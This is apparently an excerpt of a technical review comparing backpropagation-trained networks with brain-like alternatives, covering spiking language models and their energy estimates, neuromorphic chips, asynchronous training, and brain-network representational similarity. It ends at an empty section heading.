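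In large networks this advantage may disappear. Sarkar and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that if the noise in each weight shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of weights $d$ grows, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. With larger noise, the update can grow without limit for some smooth losses. The argument against rival rules would then apply to evolution strategies on large networks, because they would use a lot of computation to estimate the gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly.

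### Learning from less data

People learn language from much less text than language models do. A teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. If the brain's learning rule explains the difference, backpropagation falls far short of the lowest error achievable with a given amount of data.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the learning rule. Children also see, act and ask questions, while language models learn many more languages and facts than any child. Evolution also gives the brain a head start. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, far too few to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, but enough to specify how brain areas connect, what infants pay attention to and how synapses change. The head start may therefore include a better learning rule.

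A fairer test would train the same network on the same small body of text with two different learning rules. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words. Its winners have been transformers trained by backpropagation, so better designs and training methods can make up some of the difference without a new rule. Sarkar and colleagues found that the error kept falling as populations grew when each update used the same small amount of text, which suggests that extra computing can partly replace data. Backpropagation can also use extra computing on limited data by going through it several times.

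In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because language models have about a hundredth as many connections as a brain but contain far more knowledge than any one person has.

However, the brain and the language model face different problems. A brain has about 40,000 synapses for each second of an 80-year life, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens for each of its weights. A brain has connections to spare and needs to learn as much as possible from each experience. A language model has plenty of text but must store what it learns in fewer weights. Each method could be better for its own problem. Hinton's comparison also leaves out the synapses that people use to see and move.

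### Mortal computation

Hinton has also argued that some future hardware won't be able to use backpropagation. He made this argument in the 2022 paper that introduced the Forward-Forward algorithm. A digital chip uses enough energy to make every transistor a reliable switch, so the same weights give the same answers on any copy of the chip, and what the network has learned isn't lost if one chip breaks.

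Analog hardware could do the same multiplication with much less energy. If voltages represent the inputs and conductances represent the weights, the current through each connection is their product. But no two such chips would be exactly alike, and each would learn weights that depend on its own physical quirks. Those weights would not work on another chip, so what a chip had learned would be lost when it failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

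Hinton argues that with cheap, variable hardware, nobody would know exactly how each part responds. Backpropagation therefore could not calculate the correct gradients, and the hardware would need a learning rule that works without them.

Approximate knowledge may be enough, though. If the calculated slopes are off by a random 10% in each layer of a simple chain, the error signal is typically off by about 45% after 20 layers. The work on random feedback suggests learning can tolerate mistakes of that size. Engineers have trained optical and mechanical systems by running the forward pass on the device and the backward pass on a rough digital model of it.

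Strictly local rules are one option where no usable model exists. Evolution strategies are another, because they require only a score. In a digital example, Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch a language model that computes entirely with 8-bit integers, so it has no true slopes for backpropagation to use.

Mortal hardware also lacks one of the main advantages of data centres, where a company can train a model once and copy it to thousands of chips. During training, many copies can also share what they learn by exchanging gradients. Engineers could transfer what a mortal chip has learned only by training another chip to imitate its outputs, which is much slower. Mortal hardware makes most sense for a device that must learn for itself on very little power.

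### Hebbian updates as fast memory

Hebbian updates already have a place inside networks trained by backpropagation, as short-term memory. A network's ordinary weights normally stay fixed after training, but some networks also have fast weights, which change as the network reads its input. At each step, the network turns the current word into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It stores the value under the key in a matrix $M$, then uses the query to read from it:

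$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, \qquad o_t = M_t q_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s \cdot q_t).$$

Each entry of $M$ changes by the product of two activities, which is Hebb's rule. The output $o_t$ is a sum of past values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Linear attention, a form of transformer attention that needs less computation, works the same way. Singh cites a 2021 proof by Schlag and colleagues that linear attention is equivalent to the fast weights Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s.

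Similar keys interfere with each other. If the memory stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 4 under (0.6, 0.8), then $M$ is (7.4, 3.2), and a query of (1, 0) returns 7.4 instead of 5. Schlag and colleagues reduced this problem by storing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for its key:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T.$$

The same query then returns 5.6, and the second key returns exactly 4. This version corrects an error, but the error is local to the memory.

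A language model's memory has to keep track of which word appeared where. Singh trained a language model with 130 million weights by backpropagation, but its only memory was a set of running averages of recent activity. Its perplexity on web text was 260, compared with 33 for a GPT-2 model of similar size that trained on about five times as much text. Replacing the part that read the averages with full attention made no difference, so the averages must have lost the information. Singh also added Hebbian fast weights so that the model could adapt during use. Large updates damaged its predictions on familiar text, and small ones barely helped.

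The Dragon Hatchling, a language model that researchers at the company Pathway published in 2025, combines fast weights with a more brain-like design. Its units' activities are never negative and mostly zero. It holds short-term memory in connections that strengthen when the units at both ends are active together. The version for ordinary GPUs uses a form of linear attention and performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion weights. But backpropagation trained its slow weights, which determine what the memory stores, so the model is evidence that Hebbian updates make a good short-term memory, not that they can train a language model.

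## Spiking and asynchronous artificial networks in practice

Engineers can use backpropagation to train spiking neural networks, whose units communicate as the brain's neurons do, by pulses over time instead of continuous numbers. The main attraction is that these networks can use less energy. Because a pulse has a value of 1, the receiving unit adds the weight instead of multiplying by it, and a silent unit requires no computation in the next layer.

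On a digital chip, time advances in steps. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingMamba*, give the usual rule for a unit with voltage $u_t$ and output $s_t$ at step $t$:

$$u_t = \beta\,(u_{t-1} - \vartheta s_{t-1}) + c_t, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t \ge \vartheta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This rule describes a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in discrete time. The term $c_t$ is the weighted sum of the spikes arriving at step $t$, $\beta$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after the leak, and $\vartheta$ is the threshold, which the rule subtracts from the voltage after each spike.

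### Training through a spike

Backpropagation can't send an error back through a spike, because the slope of $s_t$ is zero or undefined. Engineers avoid the problem by using surrogate gradients, computing exact gradients of spike times, or converting an ordinary trained network into a spiking one.

#### Surrogate gradients

A surrogate gradient replaces the slope with a smooth stand-in. One common choice is

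$$\frac{ds}{du} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + k\,|u - \vartheta|)^2},$$

where $k$ sets how quickly the slope falls away from the threshold. The network still sends real spikes forward, and only the backward pass uses the stand-in.

Suppose a unit with a threshold of 1 has a voltage of 0.7 and does not fire when it should. With $k = 1$, the stand-in slope is 0.59. If the input through one weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1, the weight rises by $0.59 \times 0.5$, or about 0.30, and the voltage rises to 0.85. A second update raises the voltage to 1.04, and the unit fires.

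A surrogate gradient isn't the gradient of the actual loss, so even a very small step along it may fail to lower the loss. Training also has to store each unit's state at every time step. Still, Al Mubasher and Awad find that the spiking networks that scale best rely on surrogate gradients.

#### Exact gradients of spike times

A spike either happens or doesn't, but its timing can vary smoothly. With a steady input $RI$ above threshold, an integrate-and-fire neuron that starts from rest fires after

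$$T = \tau_m \ln \frac{RI}{RI - \vartheta},$$

with $\vartheta$ measured from the resting voltage. For a threshold of 20 millivolts, a time constant of 10 milliseconds and an input of 30 millivolts, $T$ is 11 milliseconds, and each extra millivolt brings the spike forward by about 0.6 milliseconds. If the loss depends on spike times, backpropagation can use this slope without any stand-in.

Spike times are hard to train because spikes can disappear. After a brief input, a neuron's voltage rises to a peak and decays. Lowering the input's weight delays the spike until the peak barely touches the threshold, and lowering it further removes the spike. In *Spike Mechanism of Biological Neurons May Boost Artificial Neural Networks*, Dold describes a remedy that Christian Klos and Raoul-Martin Memmesheimer published in 2025. They use a neuron whose voltage amplifies its own rise, as a real neuron's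 does near threshold. As the input weakens, the spike's delay grows smoothly toward infinity instead of the spike vanishing. After each trial, a growing extra current makes silent neurons fire, so every neuron has a spike time that training can adjust.

This is one of the few cases where a more realistic neuron is easier to train. But so far researchers have used exact methods mostly on small tasks.

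#### Conversion and distillation

Conversion starts with an ordinary network already trained by backpropagation. A unit with an output of 0.6 becomes a spiking unit that fires in 60% of the time steps. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash, 2025) explains that conversion can preserve nearly all of a network's accuracy but may need many time steps, which makes the network slow to answer.

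The number of steps grows quickly because counting spikes is an inefficient way to encode a number. A unit can fire between 0 and $T$ times in $T$ steps, so it has $T+1$ possible outputs. A binary number needs only $\log_2(T+1)$ bits, rounded up, to distinguish them. Matching a 4-bit number therefore takes 15 steps, and matching an 8-bit number takes 255.

In distillation, a spiking network learns to imitate the outputs of an ordinary one. This still requires surrogate gradients, but much less training than starting from scratch.

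### From images to language

On ImageNet, spiking networks have caught up with ordinary ones of similar size. According to Balaji and colleagues, a spiking transformer called Spikformer reached 74.81% accuracy with four time steps. In 2024 Chenlin Zhou and colleagues reported 85.65% for QKFormer, a spiking transformer with 65 million weights that they trained directly with surrogate gradients. Swin-B, an ordinary transformer from 2021 with 88 million weights, scores between 83.5% and 84.5%, depending on image size. Spiking networks can therefore learn a hard visual task, at least when they are trained by backpropagation.

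Language models are much larger, and the biggest spiking ones started as ordinary networks. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, the largest spiking model trained directly on text was SpikeGPT, with 216 million weights. The spiking models with billions of weights were made by conversion or distillation.

#### SpikingBrain

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Both began as Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that had trained on 18 trillion tokens. The team replaced most of its attention with kinds that need less computation and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. For the larger model, they also copied parts of the network to make separate experts, so that it uses only 12 billion weights for each token.

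On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the 7-billion-weight model scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for the model it came from. The 76-billion-weight model scored 73.6%, slightly below the 75.3% that the original 7-billion-weight model scored in the same test setup, but above the 69.6% scored by Llama2-70B, an ordinary model of similar size from 2023.

These scores come from versions without spikes. The spiking versions divide each activation by a threshold that depends on the average activity, then round the result to a whole number of spikes. This lowered the average score across seven tests by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. On a graphics chip, the program uses the whole numbers directly and sends no spikes.

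The smaller model is best known for starting to answer a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times sooner than Qwen2.5. The team extrapolated that figure because they could not run Qwen2.5 on a prompt that long. At 1 million tokens, they measured a speedup of 26.5 times.

The speedup came from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. Pan and colleagues tested the components separately on a model with 1.7 billion weights. The attention change cut the time to the first token by more than half on a long prompt, but lowered the MMLU score from 61.8% to 56.1%. Spike coding alone lowered the score to 61.2% and left the speed unchanged.

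#### The models of 2026

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, use a method called SDLLM to convert trained models of up to 14 billion weights into spiking ones. The converted models' units can send positive or negative spikes, which halves the number of steps. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeOPD*, instead distil spiking models from OPT, a family of ordinary models from 2022. The spiking model trains on text it has generated, and the ordinary model corrects each word.

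| Spiking model | Origin | Spiking average | Original average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDLLM, 7 billion weights, 8 steps | Converted from LLaMA2 | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| SDLLM, 14 billion weights, 8 steps | Converted from Qwen2.5 | 72.5% | 77.3% |
| SDLLM, 14 billion weights, 16 steps | Converted from Qwen2.5 | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| SpikeOPD, 0.125 billion weights | Distilled from OPT | 35.5% | 38.4% |
| SpikeOPD, 1.3 billion weights | Distilled from OPT | 44.3% | 49.7% |

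The two methods' averages cover different tests, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Using more steps recovers most of the lost accuracy but doubles the number of operations. For SpikeOPD, the gap is wider in the largest model than in the smallest. None of these models outperforms the ordinary model it came from, so the case for using them depends on whether they save energy.

### What the energy estimates count

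Most published energy savings are estimates. Researchers count a network's operations, multiply by an assumed energy per operation and add up the results. The total depends heavily on that assumption and on what the count leaves out.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the 7-billion-weight SDLLM uses 0.67 joules, compared with 3.97 joules for an ordinary version that uses 4-bit numbers. But the two versions perform similar numbers of counted operations, 0.75 trillion and 0.86 trillion. Dividing energy by operations gives 0.9 picojoules for an addition in the spiking model and 4.6 for a multiplication and addition in the ordinary one, so nearly all of the saving comes from these assumed energies. Both are standard figures for 32-bit arithmetic on an old generation of chips. Multiplying 4-bit numbers takes far less energy, so the real advantage should be much smaller. The spiking model is also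 more accurate than the 4-bit models, but only slightly more accurate than the best of them, at 61.1% to 60.6%.

Pan and colleagues calculate that SpikingBrain's arithmetic uses 97.7% less energy than 16-bit arithmetic. An average activation becomes 1.13 spikes, and each spike triggers an addition that takes 0.03 picojoules, for a total of 0.034 picojoules. A 16-bit multiplication and addition together take 1.5 picojoules, and the 8-bit equivalent takes 0.23. The reduction is 85% against the 8-bit version, which is the fairer comparison.

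This calculation includes only the energy used for arithmetic, not the energy used to fetch weights from memory. In SpikingBrain, only 18.4% of activations produce no spikes, so a chip still has to fetch the weights for the other 81.6%.

By a rough calculation, fetching an 8-bit weight from a small memory on the same chip takes 0.94 picojoules, based on the earlier figure of 7,500 femtojoules per 64 bits. If the chip uses each weight once per fetch, the ordinary version would take 1.17 picojoules per weight and the spiking version 0.80, a saving of 32% instead of 85%. If the weights come from memory beside the chip, the saving would be about 19%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even skipping the silent activations may be difficult, because memory delivers data in blocks that mix needed and unneeded weights.

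#### The spike rate that breaks even

In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) count the energy used by both computation and data movement. They pair each spiking network with an ordinary network of the same design that uses just enough bits per number to represent the same outputs. A spiking network with five time steps has six possible outputs per unit (zero to five spikes), so the matching ordinary network uses 3-bit numbers.

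The spiking network fetches a weight each time the unit behind it fires. If $s_r$ is the average chance of a spike at each step, it fetches each weight $T s_r$ times on average, while the ordinary network fetches it at most once. Ignoring small overheads, the spiking network saves energy on arithmetic when

$$T s_r < k\,(1 - \gamma),$$

where $k$ is the energy of a multiplication and addition divided by that of an addition, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the ordinary network's activations that are zero. Data movement makes the condition stricter. On typical neuromorphic hardware, Yan and colleagues calculate that a network with five steps must have a spike rate below 5.7%. Each unit can then fire only 0.29 times per input on average.

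The spiking language models of 2026 fire much more often than the 5.7% break-even rate. SpikeOPD's units fire in 17% to 19% of time steps, or about 0.7 times over the four steps for each input. SDLLM's fire in about 22% of steps, or 1.7 times over eight. The break-even rate depends on the chip and the network, but these models would need a chip that favours spikes much more strongly to break even. By comparison, a cortical neuron that fires a few times a second is silent in more than 99% of milliseconds.

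*To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about still images. With a single time step, an ordinary convolution uses 1.84 times as much energy as a spiking one, but with two steps the spiking network loses its advantage. Spiking networks suit still images poorly because, unlike sound and video, still images don't change over time, so the network has to create a sequence of steps that the task doesn't need.

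### Measurements on chips

A neuromorphic chip places memory beside computation and works mainly when spikes or other events arrive. Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-known example. Researchers can measure energy use directly on these chips instead of estimating it for each operation, but the result of a comparison depends on which conventional chip they choose and how they run it. For example, a conventional chip is much more efficient when it processes several inputs together as a batch.

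| Task | Neuromorphic chip | Ordinary chip, one input | Ordinary chip, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits as a sequence | Loihi: 0.36 mJ | Gaming GPU: 2,722 mJ | 54 mJ each, in batches of 50 |
| Hand gestures | SpiNNaker2: 23 mJ | A100 GPU: 67 mJ | 11 mJ each, in batches of 6 |
| Controlling a robot's force | Loihi 2: 0.053 mJ | Laptop processor: 3.8 mJ | Not tested |

The digit results come from *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021). Loihi's advantage over a GPU was about 7,500-fold when the GPU processed one input at a time and 148-fold when it processed a batch. The GPU used about half of its power just to stay on, so a smaller conventional chip would have been a stronger competitor. Loihi and the GPU also ran different kinds of network.

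In *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), SpiNNaker 2 and a GPU classified gestures equally accurately. The GPU used less energy when it processed inputs in batches of six or more. It took 1 millisecond to process a single input, compared with 60 milliseconds for SpiNNaker 2.

The force-control test in *Neuromorphic force-control in an industrial task* (2024) suits a neuromorphic chip because a robot needs an immediate answer to each reading and can't wait to collect a batch. Loihi 2 took 1.5 milliseconds, about the same as the processor, and used roughly a seventieth of the energy. But the energy figure for Loihi 2 excludes the background power of running the hardware, which a battery would also have to supply.

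Comparisons with small, low-power GPUs show more modest gains. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) finds that Loihi 2 is at least three times as energy-efficient as one such GPU, the Jetson Orin Nano, at removing noise from live audio. That estimate scales measured power to the speed of real audio. The Jetson also ran 32-bit arithmetic while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, so a better-tuned Jetson might narrow the gap.

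#### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. Within a layer, each weight is zero, a positive number or that number's negative. The model replaces attention with a memory of fixed size, so the computation per word doesn't grow with the length of the text.

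Loihi 2 would run the three-valued model at an estimated 41.5 tokens a second, using an estimated 405 millijoules per token. An ordinary model of similar size on the Jetson generated about 14 tokens a second at 723 millijoules each. On a much larger H100 GPU, the same three-valued model used about 10,000 millijoules per token, because generating one token at a time leaves most of that chip idle.

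The H100 has the advantage in reading a long prompt, because the whole text is available at once. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the H100 read about 85,000 tokens a second at 0.9 millijoules per token, while Loihi 2 would read 6,600 a second at 3.7 millijoules per token.

The figures for Loihi 2 are projections from preliminary tests. The model's units exchange 16-bit numbers rather than all-or-nothing spikes, and in software this version was as accurate as the original. The result is therefore evidence for low precision, nearby memory and an efficient design, but not for spikes. Qwen2, an ordinary model with 500 million weights, scored higher on the same language tests (51.1% compared with 39.6%), although Abreu and colleagues attribute much of that gap to training.

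### Why graphics chips favour dense arithmetic

A graphics chip is fast because it applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. Its circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers, and they work best when the blocks are full and the order of the numbers is known in advance. The chip can then fetch a weight once and use it for every example in a batch.

Spikes disrupt both. *Sustainable AI* (2025) points out that an event-driven network can't plan to reuse the data it fetches, because the order in which spikes will arrive is unknown. Batching also removes much of the savings from inactive inputs. If 10% of a layer's inputs are active, a chip processing one example can skip 90% of the weights. If 100 examples each activate a random 10%, the chance that a given input is inactive in all of them is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, so the chip has to fetch nearly all the weights.

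Small spiking networks can also be inefficient on a GPU because of the time it takes to start programs. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), the GPU had to start three separate programs at every time step, and each start took about 10 microseconds. For a single input, this overhead mattered more than the size of the network. Larger batches spread the overhead over many inputs and cut the energy per input by up to a factor of 20, but each answer took longer to arrive.

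In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker called this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". A research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. One of her examples is deep neural networks, which became practical on a large scale only after researchers began running them on chips designed for computer graphics. Al Mubasher and Awad give backpropagation's lead over other learning rules as another example.

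The hardware lottery is a good reason not to judge spiking networks by their speed on a GPU, but it doesn't imply that they would outperform conventional networks on hardware built for them. Neuromorphic chips offer a partial test, and so far their clearest advantages are on small tasks that need an immediate answer. The test is not entirely fair, because engineers have spent far more time and money on GPUs.

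### Chips that don't wait for a clock

Spikes and asynchrony are separate design choices. Most spiking networks run on clocked GPUs, and a network that exchanges ordinary numbers can run on hardware whose parts don't share a clock.

Even neuromorphic chips usually have some shared timing. Each Loihi 2 chip has 120 cores that work at their own pace within a time step, but no core starts the next step until all of them have finished. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with chips from the company SpiNNcloud, whose cores communicate asynchronously.

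Waiting for the slowest core at each shared step wastes time, but it makes it possible to distinguish a silent unit from one whose message is late. The language model on Loihi 2 needs this distinction if inactive units send nothing, because it repeatedly sums the squared activities of all 1,024 units in a layer. Without a shared step, the chip needs extra signals to confirm that each part has finished, and Pan and colleagues say their estimate leaves out the energy for such signals.

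### Training without waiting

Asynchrony has helped more in training, where the delays are longer. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and when all of them have to exchange gradients after every update, they must wait for the slowest chip or connection.

#### Synthetic gradients

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2016 that a layer could guess its error instead of waiting for it, which would remove update locking. A small extra network $M$ takes the layer's activity $h$ and predicts the gradient that will eventually come back:

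$$\hat{\delta} = M(h).$$

The layer immediately uses $\hat{\delta}$ to change its weights. When a better estimate $\delta$ arrives from the next layer, $M$ changes to reduce the squared difference between $\delta$ and $\hat{\delta}$.

The method works, but the true gradient also depends on the correct answer and on every later layer's weights, which keep changing. That makes the gradient hard for the small network to predict, and the network's errors affect what the layer learns. Large language models are still trained with true gradients.

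#### What staleness costs

Another approach uses real gradients but lets them arrive late. Each machine computes a gradient from its own copy of the weights, but other machines have changed the shared weights by the time it sends the result, so engineers call the gradient stale.

The effect is easiest to see with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$. If each gradient is $d$ updates old, training follows

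$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda\, w_{t-d}.$$

If $\eta\lambda = 0.5$ and the weight starts at $w = 1$, fresh gradients halve it at every update, so it approaches its best value of 0. Gradients four updates old keep moving it in the same direction after it passes 0. It reaches −1.75, then swings back to about 2.9, and the swings keep growing.

Training is stable only if

$$\eta\lambda < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}.$$

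The limit on the learning rate is 2 for fresh gradients, 0.35 for a delay of four updates, 0.15 for ten and 0.016 for a hundred. For long delays, it is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. Faster updates therefore don't shorten training if it needs proportionally more of them. Delay slows training less when noisy gradients already require a low learning rate.

Google trained its early large networks with stale gradients. In 2016, Jianmin Chen and colleagues at Google added a few spare machines, waited for most of the gradients at each update and ignored the slowest. This trained networks faster and to higher accuracy than letting every machine proceed on its own.

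#### Loosely coupled data centres

Machines can also wait for one another less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of updates. The groups then average their changes, apply the result to a shared copy and resume training from it. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary synchronous training of a small language model while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents.

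DiLoCo's groups still synchronize at fixed intervals. Bo Liu and colleagues at DeepMind tried letting each group send its update as soon as it was ready. The simple version needed more updates than the synchronous one, mainly because momentum, which carries past changes forward, amplified updates computed from outdated weights. After they changed how momentum worked, the asynchronous version learned as much per update as the synchronous one and finished sooner. Their models had at most 150 million weights, so the result doesn't show how well the change works in the largest models.

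Reinforcement learning tolerates delay even better. A language model may take minutes to write a long answer, and chips that wait for the last answer to finish sit idle. AReaL, a 2025 system, keeps generating answers with slightly old weights while other chips train the new ones. It limits how old the answers can be and corrects for the difference between the old and new weights. It trained more than twice as fast as synchronous systems without losing accuracy.

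In all these methods, each machine still runs on a clocked chip and computes exact or estimated gradients in the usual way. The useful asynchrony is between machines, where messages are slow enough that waiting for them wastes a lot of time.

### Which features transfer

Low precision has transferred most easily, because ordinary chips benefit from it as much as neuromorphic ones do. Shorter numbers take less energy to move and to multiply. A spike carries only one bit, so a spiking network needs several time steps to recover the lost precision, and sending a few bits once often takes less energy.

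The brain's sparse activity carries over to artificial networks when large groups of units are inactive together. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights unused for each token, but the chosen experts still do dense arithmetic that suits a GPU. Scattered inactive units save less, unless the chip can skip individual weights and processes one input at a time.

Placing memory beside computation saves energy with or without spikes, but it takes a lot of hardware. Abreu and colleagues fitted one block of their model on each Loihi 2 chip and took their measurements on a 32-chip system. If the number of chips grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 670 billion weights would need tens of thousands of chips.

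Dendrites may offer another way to reduce communication. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, built image networks whose units have several branches. Each branch applies its own nonlinear function, and the unit adds the results and sends a single number. With the total number of weights held constant, branched networks with a quarter as many units per layer as the standard design did about as well on ImageNet. The branched networks had no advantage in what they could learn, but each layer sent fewer numbers.

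All-or-nothing spikes haven't yet proved worthwhile in large language models, where they lower accuracy and the energy savings are still estimates. The case for them is stronger in small devices that respond to sound, touch or movement as it happens. These devices often receive little input, so a chip that does little between events can save energy for most of the day, and collecting a batch would take too long.

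## Similar function, different form

Artificial networks can recognize images and process and generate text without spikes, yet their internal activity often resembles the brain's. How surprising this is depends on which features match, because two systems can be alike in one respect and quite different in others.

### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

Two networks match in behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, including the same mistakes. They match in internal representation if their intermediate activity groups and separates inputs in the same way. They match in mechanism if corresponding parts produce that activity by the same process.

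Two calculators that always add correctly match in behaviour. If both keep track of the digit to carry, their representations match too. But if one stores that digit as a voltage and the other as the position of a gear, their mechanisms differ. A third calculator that looks up every sum in a table would match the others only in behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about how closely a model's parts must correspond to those of the system it explains. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a strict standard from 2011, under which a model explains a system only if its parts map onto the system's parts. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a looser standard that lets a model leave out detail. By their standard, a deep convolutional network can explain how the primate visual system recognises objects, even though its units aren't cells. The match still doesn't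 extend to spikes, membranes and learning rules, where brains and artificial networks differ most.

### How to compare representations

Nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. Researchers therefore show the same pictures or sentences to a network and a brain, then compare whole patterns of activity.

One method is linear prediction. It predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's unit activities. If $X$ holds the network's activity for each picture and $Y$ the recorded responses, the method chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

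$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights small so that they don't fit noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new pictures.

Suppose a layer has two units, and fitting on other pictures gave them weights of 2 and 1.

| New picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted spikes a second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
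| Cat | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.96, so the layer predicts this neuron well.

The other common method is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. It measures how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, first in the brain and then in the network, and correlates the two lists of differences. The table uses ordinary distance between activity patterns, and its values for the brain are made up.

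| Pair | Brain | Network | Network with 100 copies of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Dog and car | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 11 | 3.2 | 10.4 |

The network ranks the pairs in the same order as the brain, so the rank correlation is 1. If the network has 100 copies of unit 2, the dog is closer to the car than to the cat, and the correlation falls to 0.5. Linear prediction wouldn't change, because each copy could take a hundredth of unit 2's weight. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that RSA can make two networks look very different even if they contain the same set of distinct units.

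Linear prediction has the opposite weakness. It can stretch and mix units freely, so very different networks may all score well.

### Evidence for convergence

In the best-known early study, from 2014, Yamins and colleagues compared artificial networks with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that responds to whole objects. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The best network explained about half of the variation that wasn't noise, although it had been trained without any brain data.

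A network's layers also match the brain's visual areas in order, starting with V1, the first cortical area to process images.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did the same for language, comparing 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. In some of the data, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise. Models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better.

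The 2024 study from Ev Fedorenko's group went further by choosing sentences and images according to how similarly different models represent them. Models predicted people's brain activity better for the ones that different models represent similarly than for the ones they represent differently. This suggests that the brain shares the representations that models have in common.

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't easily show why some are more brain-like. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabeled images. The versions differed in size, amount of training or type of image. The researchers compared each one with brain scans and with magnetic recordings of brain activity, which have more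 precise timing.

- Training raised the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity from 0.03 to 0.09. In the best-predicted spot in the brain it reached 0.45.
- Size helped a little. The average was 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.
- Ordinary photographs gave higher scores than the same number of satellite images or microscope pictures of cells, though training on any of them helped.

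The model matched early visual areas soon after training began and the prefrontal cortex much later. The areas it matched last are also the ones that expand most between infancy and adulthood in people.

Raugel and colleagues changed one factor at a time, so their results are better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models. However, the scores are low. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and 0.09 for less than 1%. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the recordings, which the team did not correct for. They also tested only one family of models.

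### Better vision, worse brain models

Networks that are better at vision are not necessarily more brain-like. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested how well 135 networks predicted recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the worse it tended to predict the neurons' responses. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%.

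Each monkey saw only 14 images but looked at many different points in each, which let the researchers map which parts excited the neurons. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces. The best-fitting units in the accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal in a larger set of networks and a public benchmark. Benchmark scores rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then fell. A 2023 network outperformed people at recognising objects but matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

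The earlier study also tested a remedy. The researchers trained six networks to recognise objects by relying on the parts of images that people had marked as useful for the task. These networks predicted the neurons' activity better than any of the others and could still recognise objects, so the networks' design was not the main obstacle.

The remedy suggests one reply to the finding, which is that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of the task that shaped the visual system, because a network can raise its score by using watermarks and backgrounds that are of little use to a monkey. This reply is plausible, but it makes the convergence claim harder to test, because someone could explain away any mismatch by saying that the network had learned the wrong task.

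Raugel's results don't directly contradict Linsley's. Raugel and colleagues measured the effect of model size within one model family, where the gains were small and came mainly outside the early visual areas. Linsley and colleagues compared many families by accuracy, using recordings from neurons in one brain region.

### Matches that mislead

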